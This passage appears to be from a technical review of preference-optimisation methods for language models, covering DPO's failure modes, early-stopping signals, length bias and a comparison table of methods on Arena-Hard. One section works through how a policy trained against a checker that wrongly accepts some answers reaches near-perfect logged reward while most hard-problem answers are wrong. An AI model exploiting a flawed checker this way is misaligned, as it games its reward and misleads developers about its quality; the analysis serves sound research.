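The study attributes the decline to a problem that the SFT term is meant to fix, which is that the DPO loss does not limit the probability of responses outside the pairs. Contradictory labels make this problem worse. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often, and one label ranks the first above the second while another ranks the second above the first. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever those two are equally likely, even if both have almost no probability and the third has the rest.

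The researchers found the same behaviour in a small artificial task, where a recurrent network chose among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence in a single pair and then applied each of the three losses. Every loss moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, which rules out something peculiar to large language models as the cause.

#### Which signals to use for early stopping

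Early stopping is attractive because performance can decline early in training. In the runs with a weak KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse, so a developer who evaluated only the final model would usually miss the best one.

Training statistics are a poor guide to when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. For IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. In the UltraFeedback runs of Barla and colleagues, higher validation losses often went with higher win rates.

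The probability of preferred responses can fall whether a policy is getting better or worse. The reference policy has usually learned from these responses, so their average implicit reward is close to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which starts at zero and can only fall as the policy changes. In the TL;DR runs, win rates rose during the first part of this fall and declined later. Developers should still read the responses that become more likely, because Razin and colleagues found cases where the shift was harmful.

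A developer can monitor generation quality during training by saving checkpoints, generating answers from each and having people or a language model compare them, as the TL;DR study did. Barla and colleagues say this monitoring is impossible and conclude that early stopping is not a real option, which is too strong. The comparisons do take time, and choosing the checkpoint with the best score tends to overestimate its quality. If four equally good checkpoints each have 400 comparisons with the SFT model, and their sampling errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.6 percentage points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a second set of prompts gives a fair estimate.

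#### Tight budgets and length

A tight KL budget can make a policy rely more on length. The researchers measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by length, using the models' own answers to held-out prompts. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and, at every model size, under tighter budgets. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity to change uses the simplest pattern in the data first.

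An explicit length penalty did not fully solve this. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model it raised length-corrected win rates, but the penalised model did worse than ordinary DPO when the policy stayed close to the reference policy. A developer who changes $\beta$ should therefore retune the length penalty.

### Automatic checks instead of preference labels

Training on the model's own responses has become a major alternative to offline DPO, especially for reasoning. In May 2026, Barla and colleagues described two branches of this work, reasoning methods such as GRPO, which give each response a reward, and online DPO and related methods, which use preferences. They consider both promising in practice but note that neither has a mechanism for seeking out uncertain responses. They still expect DPO-type methods to be useful, most often as the last step of training.

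Automatic checks of the answer remove both labellers' errors and their preference for longer answers. The policy can still exploit mistakes in the checker, and this risk is greatest on hard problems.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the policy maximises the usual KL-penalised objective with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer. Training makes all accepted answers more likely by the same factor, so the proportion of correct answers among them does not change. That proportion is 85% if the starting model solves the problem 10% of the time, but only 5% if it solves it once in 1,000 attempts. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy gives accepted answers more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the logged reward looks almost perfect even though 95% of the answers to the harder problem are wrong.

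A stricter checker would correct this, as would removing problems that the starting model almost never solves. More samples would not, because the checker makes the same mistake every time. Rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, extend automatic scoring to tasks without a single correct answer, but a language model applying the rubric can also make systematic errors.

### Direct comparisons with provable methods

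Rashidinejad and Tian made the broadest direct comparison, testing more than a dozen methods on Llama 3 models. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard. DPO+SFT, χPO and POWER-DL each have some theoretical guarantee against overoptimisation, though not every guarantee applies to these runs. "Combinations" is the number of method-specific settings searched, not counting choices of learning rate and number of epochs.

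| Method | Combinations | HelpSteer2, other models' responses | UltraFeedback, other models' responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 2.4% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| DPO | 5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 29.6% | 38.4% |
| DPO+SFT | 25 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 27.0% | 39.0% |
| χPO | 15 | 5.1% | 8.9% | 35.8% | 34.7% |
| POWER-DL | 16 | 21.5% | 17.3% | 34.8% | 41.5% |
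| cDPO (label smoothing) | 25 | 8.5% | 11.4% | 34.4% | 39.5% |
| IPO | 5 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | 4 | 11.2% | 14.7% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| SimPO | 16 | 13.7% | 16.4% | 32.6% | 26.8% |

The heuristics ORPO and SimPO beat both DPO+SFT and χPO on responses written by other models. ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response with a term that raises that response's odds relative to the rejected one. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, ORPO also beats χPO in all four settings, by more than 10 points in two and by about 1 point in the other two, where the lead could be due to chance. Label smoothing beats DPO+SFT in every column of the table, but by less than 1 point in two of them.

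The methods rank differently when the models train on their own responses. χPO has the highest score on HelpSteer2, and DPO+SFT beats SimPO by 12 points on UltraFeedback. POWER-DL is the only method in the table that beats DPO in all four settings, so one favourable data set can't explain its advantage. However, Rashidinejad and Tian developed POWER-DL and ran the comparison themselves.

Chat benchmark scores can hide losses elsewhere. Compared with the starting models, SimPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems in all four settings, by 1.0 to 13.7 points. POWER-DL's changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 7.1. DPO lost 4.6 points in one setting and gained in the others. In the setting that used HelpSteer2 with other models' responses, a developer who looked only at the chat benchmarks would have preferred SimPO to DPO and missed SimPO's largest loss in mathematics.

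#### Tuning and a possible error in one baseline

The comparison also shows how much tuning each method needs. Rashidinejad and Tian considered two learning rates per method. If they tried every combination, DPO required 10 training runs, ORPO 8, χPO 30, SimPO and POWER-DL 32 each, and DPO+SFT 50. They also chose the number of epochs, up to three for UltraFeedback and seven for HelpSteer2. Having a guarantee did not reduce the tuning, because the theorems rarely give a usable value for each setting.

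The final models were chosen by how well they ranked held-out pairs. The TL;DR study found that this ranking accuracy has little relation to the quality of a DPO model's answers. Some methods may therefore score lower because the selection rule picked a poor checkpoint.

The full comparison's results for length-regularised DPO are not good evidence against length penalties. The method scores below ordinary DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval in every setting. But the formula that Rashidinejad and Tian list for it has the opposite sign from the one Park and colleagues derived, so it would encourage long answers. This may be only a misprint, but the results are consistent with a real error. On HelpSteer2 with other models' responses, the method's raw win rate is 15.2% and its length-controlled rate is 11.0%, which suggests that long answers raised the raw figure. For ordinary DPO, the length-controlled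 rate is higher than the raw rate.

#### Why scores from different papers do not settle the matter

Results for the same method vary between papers by as much as the methods differ from each other. When Meng and colleagues trained the Llama 3 instruct model on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 4.4 points above DPO's. When Rashidinejad and Tian followed a similar procedure, it was 1 point below. Comparing only each method's best published score would hide this reversal.

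The direct tests also have gaps. Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with χPO and DPO+SFT but not with SimPO or ORPO. Chen and colleagues compared DPO-COV with versions of it that contain only one remedy. None of these comparisons includes a reward-model ensemble, so they do not show whether a pessimistic ensemble with PPO would beat a provable variant of DPO.

### Compute and failures

How much computation a method needs depends more on its design than on whether it has a proof. SimPO and ORPO need slightly less than DPO, DPO+SFT or χPO because they do not compute probabilities under the reference policy. Both kinds of ensemble need more. An ensemble of reward models slows training but leaves the developer with one ordinary policy to use, whereas PEPO slows every answer.

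Rashidinejad and Tian prove that two heuristics, IPO and SimPO, fail at every setting on the problem in which a single unlucky label favours a bad response. SimPO also fails at every setting when unlucky labels count against a good response, but so do some methods with guarantees.

A proof lists conditions that a developer can check. For example, a developer could have used the data assumption in χPO's theorem to anticipate the method's poor scores on other models' responses. SimPO has no such condition to explain why it beat DPO by 3 points on its own HelpSteer2 responses but lost by nearly 12 on its own UltraFeedback responses. A developer who moves SimPO to a new data set should therefore also train a DPO model on that data and compare the two.
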